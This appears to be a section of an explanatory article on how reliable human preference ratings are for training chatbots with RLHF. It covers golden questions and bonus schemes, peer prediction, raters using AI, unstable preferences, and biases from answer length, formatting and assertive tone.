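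Golden questions are test items with a known good answer, mixed into the ordinary work. In the example above, if raters always get them right when they are careful, the rater who is careful on 90% of items scores 95% and the one who is careful on half scores 75%. Telling them apart takes about 30 golden questions, compared with about 40 repeated items. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) derive two requirements for golden questions in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. The answer must be nearly certain, and the question must look like the ordinary items, or raters will make an effort only on the golden questions.

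To find such questions inexpensively, they also propose running a reward model over the comparisons and keeping the ones where it is most confident. Human experts can then remove any doubtful items. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded human choice in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred questions, since raters can learn to recognise a small set.

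An attention check is blunter. It simply tells the rater which option to select. Liu, Cai and colleagues compared the two methods with 90 raters from Prolific, each of whom made nine comparisons and had to choose the safer answer. Two of the nine were tests. For half the raters these were golden questions, and for the other half the same two questions carried an added instruction to pick a particular response. Everyone received a base payment and could earn a bonus worth half as much again by passing both tests. The researchers then looked at the other seven comparisons, all of which had fairly clear answers:

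- With golden questions, raters who passed were right 92.2% of the time, and those who failed 81.1%.
- With attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

Golden questions separated good raters from bad ones somewhat better, as one would expect, since passing them requires the same reading as the real work. But each group had only 45 people, and someone guessing at random gets two golden questions right a quarter of the time, so the difference between the methods could easily be chance.

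Golden questions can also miss raters who skim everything, because a glance is often enough to spot an obviously better answer. These raters may pass every test and still guess on the close calls. A sensible developer would use golden questions to catch people who don't read at all, and repeated items to learn something about the harder comparisons.

### Should a bonus have a cutoff?

A developer that can measure care, even poorly, can pay raters for it. The usual scheme is a threshold bonus, in which every rater gets a base payment and those who pass the check get an additional fixed sum. The main alternative is linear pay, in which each match or correct test answer earns the same small amount.

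Liu and colleagues compare the two mathematically. In their analysis, the developer announces a payment rule, and the rater then chooses how careful to be, weighing the expected money against the effort. The rater dislikes risk, and even a careful rater can fail a check through bad luck, so the developer has to pay extra to make the risk acceptable. If the rater didn't mind risk, linear pay based on a single checked item would already give the developer the ideal result. The researchers ask how far the developer falls short of what it could achieve if it could see each rater's care directly, and how quickly the shortfall shrinks as it checks more items.

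With $n$ checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under linear pay, but more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, under a threshold bonus. Going from 25 checked items to 100 cuts the shortfall to about a quarter of its size under linear pay and to about two-fifths under a threshold bonus. Liu and colleagues also prove that no payment rule can shrink the shortfall faster than $1/n$.

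The threshold does worse because raters adjust their effort to it. If a rater's care were fixed, more checks would soon make the outcome nearly certain. But a rater comfortably above the cutoff can ease off and still expect the bonus, so raters drift down towards the cutoff, where getting the bonus depends largely on chance. In the check with 40 repeated items and a cutoff of 29 matches, a rater who is careful on 80% of items gets the bonus about 74% of the time, one at 90% gets it 96% of the time, and one at 100% almost always gets it. Moving from 80% to 90% raises the chance of a bonus by 22 percentage points, while moving from 90% to 100% raises it by only 4. Each step adds about three matches, so linear pay would reward both about equally.

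Liu, Cai and colleagues extend the threshold result to a much wider range of checks, including ones that score the quality of written answers, and find the same rate. They also argue that a developer who sets a threshold can predict roughly how careful raters will be, which is harder under linear pay.

It is unclear how much of this applies to real raters. The raters in the model know exactly how their effort affects their chances, which few real raters could work out. Neither Liu and colleagues' comparison of payment rules nor the Prolific experiment tests whether a bonus makes anyone more careful. The comparison used existing datasets and assumed how raters would respond. In the experiment, everybody could earn the same bonus, so the results are about detecting careless raters.

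### Experiments on pay and purpose

In two MTurk experiments published in 2009, years before chatbots needed raters, Mason and Watts found that higher pay got people to do more work, but not better work. They attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a value by the first number one sees. Workers who were paid more also thought the work was worth more, so they felt no better paid than anyone else and were no more motivated. However, a quota system produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate, which pays for each item.

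That doesn't contradict Liu and colleagues' result on cutoffs, because a quota depends on the amount of work and not on its measured quality. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) ran randomised experiments on bonuses for quality and found tasks for which they improved the work. On those tasks, Ho and colleagues report, the exact threshold for the bonus made little difference, which is reassuring for a developer who has to pick one without knowing much about its raters. A bonus presumably helps only where trying harder leads to a better answer, so there may be little to gain on a comparison that is purely a matter of taste.

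The size of the bonus seems to matter less than whether it changes. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) reports two more MTurk experiments in which the size alone affected neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two tasks of the same type in a row, changing the bonus between them affected both quality and effort. This fits with anchoring, since workers who don't know what a task should pay can still notice that the pay has changed.

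Developers can also motivate people by telling them what the work is for. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, Chandler and Kapelner (2012) hired 2,471 MTurk workers in the US and India to mark cells in medical images. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. One group learned that they were marking tumour cells to help cancer researchers, and the researchers thanked them. A second group was told only to mark "objects of interest". A third got the same instructions and a warning that nobody would record their work. All of them earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 for the second, and so on down to 2, and could stop whenever they liked.

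| | Tumour cells | No explanation | Work discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed at least one image | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Completed five or more | 46% | 37% | 34% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| Average hourly earnings | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Purpose mostly affected how much work people did. The tumour group was more willing to start and to continue as the pay shrank, but it was not reliably more accurate than the group given no explanation. People told that their work would be discarded did not reliably complete fewer images, but they worked less carefully, and their accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower when each image counts equally.

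Chandler and Kapelner did not find that Indian workers responded less to meaning, though they had expected this because more Indian workers relied on MTurk as their main income. They also found that accuracy was 14 points lower on images after a worker's tenth. They suspect that people who did that many were working too fast.

It is unclear whether the third group became discouraged or realised that nobody would check. Either way, raters should know that somebody uses their choices, and it costs a developer nothing to tell them. But these experiments are old and, unlike many comparisons of chatbot answers, marking the centre of a cell has a right answer. I expect the broad pattern to hold for chatbot comparisons, but I would not rely on the percentages.

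### Paying raters to predict one another

Another way to check raters when there is no correct answer is to compare them with each other. The crudest version pays a rater for agreeing with another rater who judged the same comparison. In the earlier example of the joke about a religion, a rater from the 20% minority who honestly picks the plain answer matches a random colleague 20% of the time, but could match 80% of the time by picking the joke, so the scheme pays people to guess what the majority likes. Raters who can coordinate might also all click the left-hand answer and collect every bonus.

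Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser published a cleverer scheme, called peer prediction, in 2005. The developer treats each rater's choice as a forecast of what another rater will choose, and pays more for better forecasts. People often take their own taste as a clue to other people's. Suppose the developer knows that raters who prefer the plain answer think 30% of others do too, while raters who prefer the joke think 17.5% of others prefer the plain answer. It then counts a vote for the plain answer as a forecast that the other rater has a 30% chance of picking the plain answer, and a vote for the joke as a forecast that this chance is 17.5%. The rater's score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other rater's actual choice.

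A rater who prefers the plain answer, and thinks 30% of others do, now does best by being honest. Their average score is −0.61, compared with −0.66 if they pretend to prefer the joke. (The developer adds a constant so that nobody owes money.) But an honest rater who prefers the joke earns more, with an expected score of −0.46, because majority tastes are easier to predict.

The scheme also fails for a rater who knows the population too well. Members of a religious minority may know that only 20% of people share their view. They can then expect −0.53 for picking the plain answer and −0.50 for picking the joke, so they do better by lying.

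Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, doesn't require the developer to know what raters believe. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer then scores

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

where the average is a geometric mean, and raters earn further points for accurate predictions. Under this rule, an answer does well by being more common than people predicted, and it doesn't have to be popular. If 20% of raters pick the plain answer and the average prediction was 10%, each of them scores 0.69. The joke, at 80% against a predicted 90%, scores −0.12. Prelec's argument for honesty again relies on people using their own taste as a clue. Those who hold a view expect it to be more common than other people do, so each of them should expect their true answer to beat the predictions.

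The minority scores poorly when raters overestimate its size. If raters had predicted 30% for the plain answer, its supporters would score −0.41 for being honest, while the joke's fans would score 0.13. Raters could easily overestimate a small group that gets a lot of news coverage. A rater who already knows the true shares has no reason to treat their own taste as a clue to them, so the argument for honesty fails for that rater here as well.

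There is some evidence that thinking about peers helps with other kinds of task. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, tested social and financial incentives on workers doing content analysis in an online labour market. Most of the incentives had weak effects, but accuracy improved when the researchers combined a financial incentive with asking workers to think about how their peers would respond. In content analysis, this may well prompt a closer reading. When raters are asked which answer they personally prefer, the same instruction risks making them report somebody else's preference.

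The truth serum is also expensive. It needs many raters for every comparison and an extra answer from each of them, whereas Ouyang's team had only one person judge most comparisons. Repeated items are a better choice for preference data because each rater is compared only with themselves.

### When a chatbot does the rating

All of these checks work only if raters have to make an effort to pass them. A rater who pastes both answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends could pass most of them with hardly any effort. Chatbots can be very consistent, are likely to agree with a reward model on the clear-cut cases that make good golden questions, and follow the instructions in attention checks. The developer then pays human rates for the chatbot's choices and records them as human judgments.

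In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used a text classifier and keystroke records to estimate that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers had used a language model to write summaries. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin paid 250 Americans on MTurk and Prolific to fill in a survey about drones and privacy, with both open-ended and multiple-choice questions (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They recorded keystrokes, pasting, mouse activity and switches between browser tabs. The share of people who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on MTurk. Everyone in the study had an approval rate above 98% on their platform, so the usual filter for reliable workers had not excluded those who used AI.

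Nobody knows for certain which of those answers came from AI, and each version of the survey had only about 50 participants. Some Prolific participants use AI too. In a survey cited by *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 34% said they used language models for open-ended questions. Still, the gap Xu and Malkin found is so wide that it is unlikely to be due to chance, and it suggests that where a developer recruits matters more than any trick in the questionnaire.

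Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers from August 2025 to March 2026 about their experience with AI-written survey answers. Of the 100 respondents who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed AI use. The figure was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed it. The two most common clues were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast completion, each mentioned by 64% of the 44. Nine of the 155 people who completed the survey said they had used AI for parts of it.

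Cheating is harder to detect in comparisons than in written answers, because the rater only clicks and leaves no writing to examine. Developers also can't check whether the rater pasted text into an answer box, which was one of the best clues in Xu and Malkin's study. They can still see how long the rater took, and whether the rater copied the text or left the page, but an honest rater may copy a sentence into a search engine to check a fact. Asking raters to explain some of their choices restores the written evidence but slows the work.

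Fully automated respondents may become a bigger problem. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants, but they collected their data before AI agents that can operate a web browser were generally available. They later tested such agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity on surveys. The agents' behaviour varied, but they often admitted to being AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people. Asking respondents outright whether they are AI is therefore worthwhile, though it won't stop someone who sets up an agent to lie.

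The other countermeasures have a mixed record:

- **Asking people not to use AI** costs honest raters nothing. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, they found no suspected AI use at all, but so few people there used it anyway that the request may have made no difference.
- **Blocking copy and paste** reduced AI use on MTurk, but the quality of the data got worse. It also gets in the way of raters who check facts.
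- **Recording keystrokes and pasting** gave Xu and Malkin fairly reliable clues. Honest raters pay for it with their privacy, since this is surveillance of people at work.
- **Software that detects AI-written text** is unreliable, especially on short answers.

False accusations are the most serious harm, and their number depends heavily on how common AI use is, so a clue that is good enough to act on in one pool of raters can be grossly unfair in another. For example, a test might catch 80% of AI users and wrongly flag 10% of honest raters. In a pool of 100 people where 10 use AI, it would flag 8 of them along with 9 honest raters, so most of the people it accused would be innocent. If 80 of the 100 used AI, it would flag 64 of them and only 2 honest raters.

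Researchers often act on such clues anyway. Of the 44 who had noticed AI use, 39% rejected workers' submissions, 39% blocked workers, and 16% withheld payment. On platforms where employers demand an approval rate of 98%, a few mistaken rejections can shut an honest person out of future work. A developer can avoid this by discarding suspicious data but still paying for it. Xu and Malkin paid every participant, including those they suspected, at a cost of $1.25 or $2.50 each.

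## Do ratings record stable preferences?

A rater can read both answers carefully and still give a judgement that means little. RLHF assumes that raters have preferences and that those preferences stay roughly the same from day to day. Survey researchers and psychologists have doubted both assumptions since the 1960s, mainly because of how people answer questions about politics and gambling.

### Opinions people don't have

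In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the same people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers were so weakly related that many people might as well have answered at random. Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. People give such answers to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results can change substantially when "don't know" is an option.

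Choosing between two answers is usually easier than judging a government policy. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply these ideas to RLHF, don't claim that most ratings are non-attitudes, but they expect non-attitudes when raters judge routine greetings or questions they have never thought about. For example, someone who knows nothing about nuclear engineering can still move a slider to rate how dangerous a request about reactors is.

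### Preferences formed while answering

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic asked people to choose between two bets and to put a price on each. One bet offered a good chance of a small prize, and the other a small chance of a big one. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second, which is inconsistent with a fixed ranking of the two. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question draws attention to.

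A constructed preference isn't random. Ghafouri's team found a case in which a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, and the same rater scored this response 87 out of 100 on one occasion and 54 on another. The response could reasonably seem balanced or evasive, so both scores may reflect something the rater cares about.

The way an answer appears on the screen can also change people's judgement of it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. When a model had already answered the same prompt, the site randomly either had it write a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed the old one all at once. The 265 texts that visitors saw both ways won 57% of decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared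 at once. Voters also called the instant version less complete and more often incorrect, though the words were identical. Gradual text may be easier to follow, or may look as if more work went into it, but the votes don't show which.

Raters' explanations are a poor guide to why they chose an answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people on Prolific make 20 comparisons each and explain some of them. Four times per person, the page asking for an explanation presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. They objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. In 42 cases the explanation drew on the swapped answer, in 69 it still described the answer they had picked, and in the remaining 71 it was too vague to tell. Wu never asked these people to choose again, so the experiment doesn't show that their choices were arbitrary. But developers who ask for reasons as a check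 on raters' work may get reasons the raters made up afterwards.

### One criterion, several meanings

"Helpful" can mean informative to one rater, comforting to another and practical to a third. If these raters disagree, a developer may conclude that they have different values and consider separate models for them, even though a clearer instruction would have resolved the disagreement.

Repeating items won't reveal this problem, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will rate consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria and checking whether particular items work differently for different groups. In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), raters who labelled texts for qualities such as reasoning and compassion complained that some definitions were "too broadly open to interpretation". They spent a lot of time debating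 these definitions and found weekly meetings helpful. Such meetings should bring raters' interpretations closer together, though the group may simply adopt the interpretation of its most persuasive member.

### Asking the same person again

The obvious way to test whether a preference is stable is to ask for it twice. Most preference datasets don't allow this, so Ghafouri's team looked for accidental repeats in PRISM and near-repeats in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The team used software to convert each prompt into numbers that represent its meaning, then paired prompts rated by the same person if their similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 means identical. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by 15 points or more, about one standard deviation of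 such differences.

By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. Both figures probably overstate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers, so in the other 71 the rater may have liked one answer better. The PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of these the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. The researchers also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, close to the 55% in a larger pool of 43,933 pairs with similar prompts. Many pairs in that pool may also be different models' answers to one prompt.

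The cleanest evidence is 44 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all the same. The scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers sorted these pairs by the most likely cause:

| Classification | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | The answer about Kanye West got 87 and 54 |
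| Measurement artifact, such as a misread answer | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's words got 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | A chatbot's agreement with a political statement got 63 and 85 |

All 18 pairs with greetings, thanks and similar content ended up in the first group. This is not very surprising, since the researchers used the type of content to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference. Comparison with other answers may also explain the inconsistent ratings of the greeting, because PRISM participants saw up to four opening answers together, and a plain "Hi there!" could look poor next to a warmer one. The 44 pairs include only inconsistent ones, so they don't show how often people rate an identical answer consistently.

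PluriHarms includes seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that three of these pairs made the same request, worded differently. A rater's scores for the two prompts were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, but differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

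The team's most important result is that a developer who leaves out inconsistent raters can change which prompts are judged harmful. In simulations, groups of five raters decided by majority whether each PluriHarms prompt was harmful, with 50 points as the cutoff. Leaving out the inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters also gave scores 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistent raters' scores weren't just random variation around the same opinion.

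The researchers measured inconsistency without relying on repeated items. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the variation in each person's scores within a theme with the variation in a random selection of that person's scores. Someone who gives every self-harm prompt 95 therefore counts as consistent, while someone who scores a request for safety advice differently from a request for a method may count as inconsistent, even though they could well be the more careful reader. The analysis also appears to split raters at the median, which would discard half of them. Keeping only the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and keeping only the inconsistent half changed it on 11, but these counts don't show which verdicts were right. Filtering raters this way would probably make the chatbot stricter, but Ghafouri's team says it is still unclear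 whether this would improve a reward model.

Planned retests are small but easier to interpret. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judge the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Some of the other 24 judgments may have changed to ties rather than reversed, since raters could also answer "about the same". *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studied a rhetorical habit in research papers, using labels that included "annoying". Two people unknowingly labelled 80 items a second time. One gave the same label to 61 items and the other to 67.

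These results are a problem for developers who use repeated items to catch careless raters, because the ten people in the retest may have read everything and changed their minds. The earlier calculation assumed that a careful person repeats a choice 90% of the time. Under that assumption, a match rate of 68% would mean that the rater was careful on only 45% of items if they neglected the same items both times ($0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.45 = 0.68$), or 67% if their lapses on the two occasions were independent ($0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.67^2 = 0.68$).

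### Scores that contradict comparisons

Chatbot ratings show reversals similar to those Lichtenstein and Slovic found. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, comparisons between the same answers. For 500 pairs judged by people, the two formats gave the same result only 40.6% of the time.

Most of the conflicts were mild. In 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. In 14%, the two formats gave opposite winners. Among pairs where both formats gave a winner, about one in three had opposite winners. Some of this may be disagreement between people, because the scores and comparisons didn't necessarily come from the same raters. But the format seems to matter too. In one example, raters comparing answers preferred a dense one to a dull one, while raters scoring the answers one at a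 time marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal's team trained one reward model on comparisons and another on scores, using judgements from GPT-3.5, and had each pick the best of 64 answers from a small chatbot. When people evaluated the picks by comparison, the reward model trained on comparisons raised the chatbot's win rate against a reference model by 11.2 percentage points, and the one trained on scores raised it by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. The difference between the last two is too small to matter, so a developer's view of how much the choice of training data mattered would have depended on the kind of evaluation used.

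### What agreement rates can show

Developers more often measure inter-rater agreement, which doesn't require anyone to judge an item twice. For chatbot answers it tends to be modest:

| Study | Judgements compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | InstructGPT's training raters with one another | 73% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowd workers with Anthropic's researchers | 63% |
| Bansal and colleagues | One rater with the majority of three others | 62.7% |
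| Wu | Prolific raters with the existing labels in Anthropic's public dataset | 56.1% |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. Bansal's raters could declare a tie, for example, and two ratings counted as half an agreement if only one was a tie. Agreement also depends on the answers being compared, and a developer can raise it by including more pairs with one obviously bad answer. At the high end, the scores of nine people who rated 300 answers for *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967.

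Low agreement can't tell a developer why people disagree. Suppose two raters agree 63% of the time. One possibility is that everybody has firm tastes and about 75% of people prefer the more popular answer in each pair. Another is that all raters agree on 26% of pairs and flip a coin on the rest, since

$$0.26 + 0.74 \times 0.5 = 0.63$$

The disagreement in the first case is information about what people want, whereas three-quarters of the comparisons in the second contain no such information. Retesting would distinguish the two cases, because people with firm tastes would repeat every choice and the others would repeat only 63%.

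High agreement among raters doesn't guarantee good ratings either. If every rater picks the more confident answer without checking the facts, they will agree perfectly, and the reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores.

### Tired, hurried and upset raters

A rater's judgement may also change with the rater's condition. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over roughly ten weeks, agreement beyond chance fell from 0.92 to 0.60. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests they were labelling without much thought. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on those labelled more than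 a day apart. It was not related to how fast the students worked.

The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines at the students' university, so tiredness is a plausible explanation, but nobody varied the workload experimentally. People who label the same tweet in the same minute may also be sitting together and talking. Evidence from other occupations is mixed on decision fatigue, the idea that making many decisions worsens later ones. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* describes nurses who made more conservative decisions the longer they went without a break. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) found no such effect among staff of a national telephone advice service.

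Time pressure may affect people's decisions even after it ends. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with an AI's help, sometimes under time pressure. After a pressured round, they performed much the same even when the pressure was removed. If raters behave likewise, a developer who rushes them can't undo the effect by giving them more time later in the day.

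*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that raters under sustained strain may prefer different answers, perhaps ones that offer strong, immediate emotional reassurance, and that chatbots could learn this preference. The paper sets out predictions and a plan for testing them, but has no data. Disturbing material does upset some raters. About 62% of those surveyed for *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) said at least once that rating toxic text affected them worse than similar work, although only 2.3% of 533 survey responses in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reported this.

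It is plausible, but much less clear, that being upset changes which answer a rater picks. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) found that people who had seen toxic content online had 22% lower odds of rating new content as toxic, while people who had been its targets had 48% higher odds. These are differences between people, who may have differed before they saw anything toxic. A proper test, which no one has yet run, would randomly assign raters to an hour of distressing or neutral work and have them judge the same chatbot answers before and after.

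### When errors cancel out

The standard defence of RLHF is that unstable preferences don't matter much with enough data. The Bradley-Terry formula already treats choices as partly random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who would pick answer 1 in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. If raters choose at random between two polite greetings, the reward model should learn on average that the two are about equally good, which is true.

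The defence works for independent errors but, as with the MTurk workers' ratings of summaries, not for shared ones. Suppose an answer deserves a score of $q$, each rater adds a personal error $e_i$, and something in the task adds an error $b$ to everyone's score. The average over $n$ raters is

$$q + b + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + \dots + e_n}{n}$$

If the personal errors are independent, have a mean of zero and are typically 20 points in size, averaging the ratings of 100 people typically leaves a personal error of about 2 points, and averaging those of 400 leaves about 1 point. Hiring more raters does not change the shared error $b$.

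Two of the reworded pairs in PluriHarms show the difference. One asked in two ways how to find weaknesses in an app, and 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart. But the average scores were 48.2 and 49.3, so individual errors nearly cancelled out. The reactor pair had a similar share of large differences, 24%, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Most of a 15-point gap like that would survive any number of extra raters. (Some raters may have thought that ignoring alarms really was worse, in which case the gap isn't entirely an error.)

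Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about strain. Suppose rested raters choose a reassuring answer over a more measured one 45% of the time, and strained raters do so 65% of the time. If half the comparisons come from strained raters, the reassuring answer wins 55% overall. The reward model then scores it 0.20 higher than the measured answer, whereas with rested raters alone it would score it 0.20 lower. Adding raters also improves precision less when their errors are even partly shared. If raters' errors have a correlation of just 0.1, averaging 100 raters is only about as precise as averaging 9 independent ones.

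Evidence that pooled ratings are reproducible doesn't settle whether they record stable preferences. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collected people's preferences about advertisements in chatbots' answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves. The halves gave almost the same results, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 in the two conditions. This is good evidence that individual noise averaged out, but anything that affected all the raters would be in both halves, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

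The effect of labelling errors also depends on which pairs they affect. Wu reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's public dataset and trained two small reward models on the altered data. Reversing a random 10% reduced accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing the labels on the clearest 30% of pairs left the models' ability to separate good answers from bad largely intact, while reversing those on the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. Real raters who waver on close pairs would get about half of them right, so the damage should be smaller than in Wu's test. Still, the ten people in the retest changed their minds most often on close pairs.

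Ghafouri's team suggests repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, spaced well apart, and giving raters an "unsure" option. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is too few to judge an individual fairly, but pooling the repeats across raters would show which kinds of question produce unstable answers. Detecting errors that raters share requires a different test, in which the developer randomly varies the wording, the display or the working conditions and checks whether the average rating changes.

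## What sways raters other than the quality of the answer?

Averaging ratings doesn't remove the errors that raters share, so the biggest risk for a developer is features that sway many raters the same way. These include an answer's length, formatting and tone, whether it agrees with the user, how familiar it sounds, and whether raters see it first.

Being swayed by an answer's format or tone isn't always a mistake. A rater may really want a short list or a warm tone, and a developer who "corrects" that preference makes the chatbot worse. "Bias" here means an error by the rater's own standards, in which the rater set out to judge one thing, such as accuracy, and something else changed the verdict. This is easy to show for the order of two answers, since nobody believes that an answer deserves to win for being first, but much harder to show for length.

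### Length

Longer answers are more likely to contain what the reader hoped to find, and they look as if more work went into them. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) found that, across 14 commonly used preference datasets, the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones.

Raters' preference for longer answers can be slight. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used WebGPT, a public dataset of 19,600 human comparisons between long answers to questions. Always picking the longer answer would match the rater's choice only 55.7% of the time. But when the researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, and then trained a chatbot on the reward model's scores, the chatbot's average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

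To see how much of the rise in score came from length, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain remained. The figure was 27% for a dataset of conversations with machine-generated labels, and 53% for technical questions where upvotes determined the preferred answer. They also trained a chatbot without a reward model, rewarding it only for reaching a target length. On the WebGPT questions, AI models acting as raters preferred its answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the chatbot trained on human choices. These simulated raters may themselves favour longer answers, which would inflate both percentages.

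Human raters may have good reason to prefer longer answers. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that people often want more detail, and sometimes ask for it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), quality ratings rose with length only until answers became repetitive. So raters seem to like what longer answers usually contain, such as detail, and the error is mostly in the reward model, which rewards length itself.

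A fairer test would change one feature of an answer and leave the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), a study of biases in reward models, used a language model to rewrite answers this way. One instruction made an answer broader and shallower, and another made it more concrete at roughly the same length. A rater who preferred the vaguer version would find it hard to justify the choice.

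Singhal's team tried several remedies, and none worked on all three datasets. One was to discard comparisons until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked very well on the technical questions. Answers were shorter than before training (148 tokens against 203), and the simulated raters preferred them to those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so it had apparently learned little besides length. Adding artificial pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to some other prompt was a better compromise there. It halved the correlation between length and score, from 0.72 to 0.35, without reducing accuracy. Subtracting points for length often stopped the training from improving the score at all.

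### Lists and formatting

Headings and bullet points help a rater find the main points without reading every sentence, but they also make an answer look well organised before the rater knows whether it is right. The French experiment with text that appeared gradually or all at once showed how much presentation can change votes even when the words are identical, though it didn't vary the formatting.

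The usual remedy is a style control, which adds the visible differences between two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(\text{answer 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2 + \gamma_1 d_1 + \gamma_2 d_2 + \dots)}}$$

Here $d_1$ might be the difference in length, $d_2$ the difference in the number of list items, and so on. Fitting the formula to many votes gives each $\gamma$ (gamma), which measures how strongly that feature sways votes, while the scores $r$ account for everything else. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, offers a ranking adjusted this way.

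Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, but in only 52% when both answers have the same formatting. Controlling for formatting reduces the gap between their log-odds scores from 0.41 to 0.08, treating the other 0.33 as an effect of style. This is fair if the winner uses bullet points everywhere. But if it uses them only for recipes and instructions, where people want them, the adjustment underrates the model. The developer can't tell from the votes alone which is the case.

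Rewriting an answer in a different format can sway raters. To test this, a developer could show the same answer as prose to some raters and as a list to others, and ask both groups how good and how accurate it is. If the list gets higher scores for quality, that may be a matter of taste, but if it also gets higher scores for accuracy, the raters have made a mistake, because both versions state the same facts.

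### An assertive tone

People often take confidence as a sign of knowledge. Hosking's team tested this by giving five models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Raters from Prolific then marked whether each answer contained various kinds of error, and the researchers carefully checked about 60 answers in each tone themselves. Leaving out answers that refused the request, the shares with a factual error were:

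| Tone | According to raters | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

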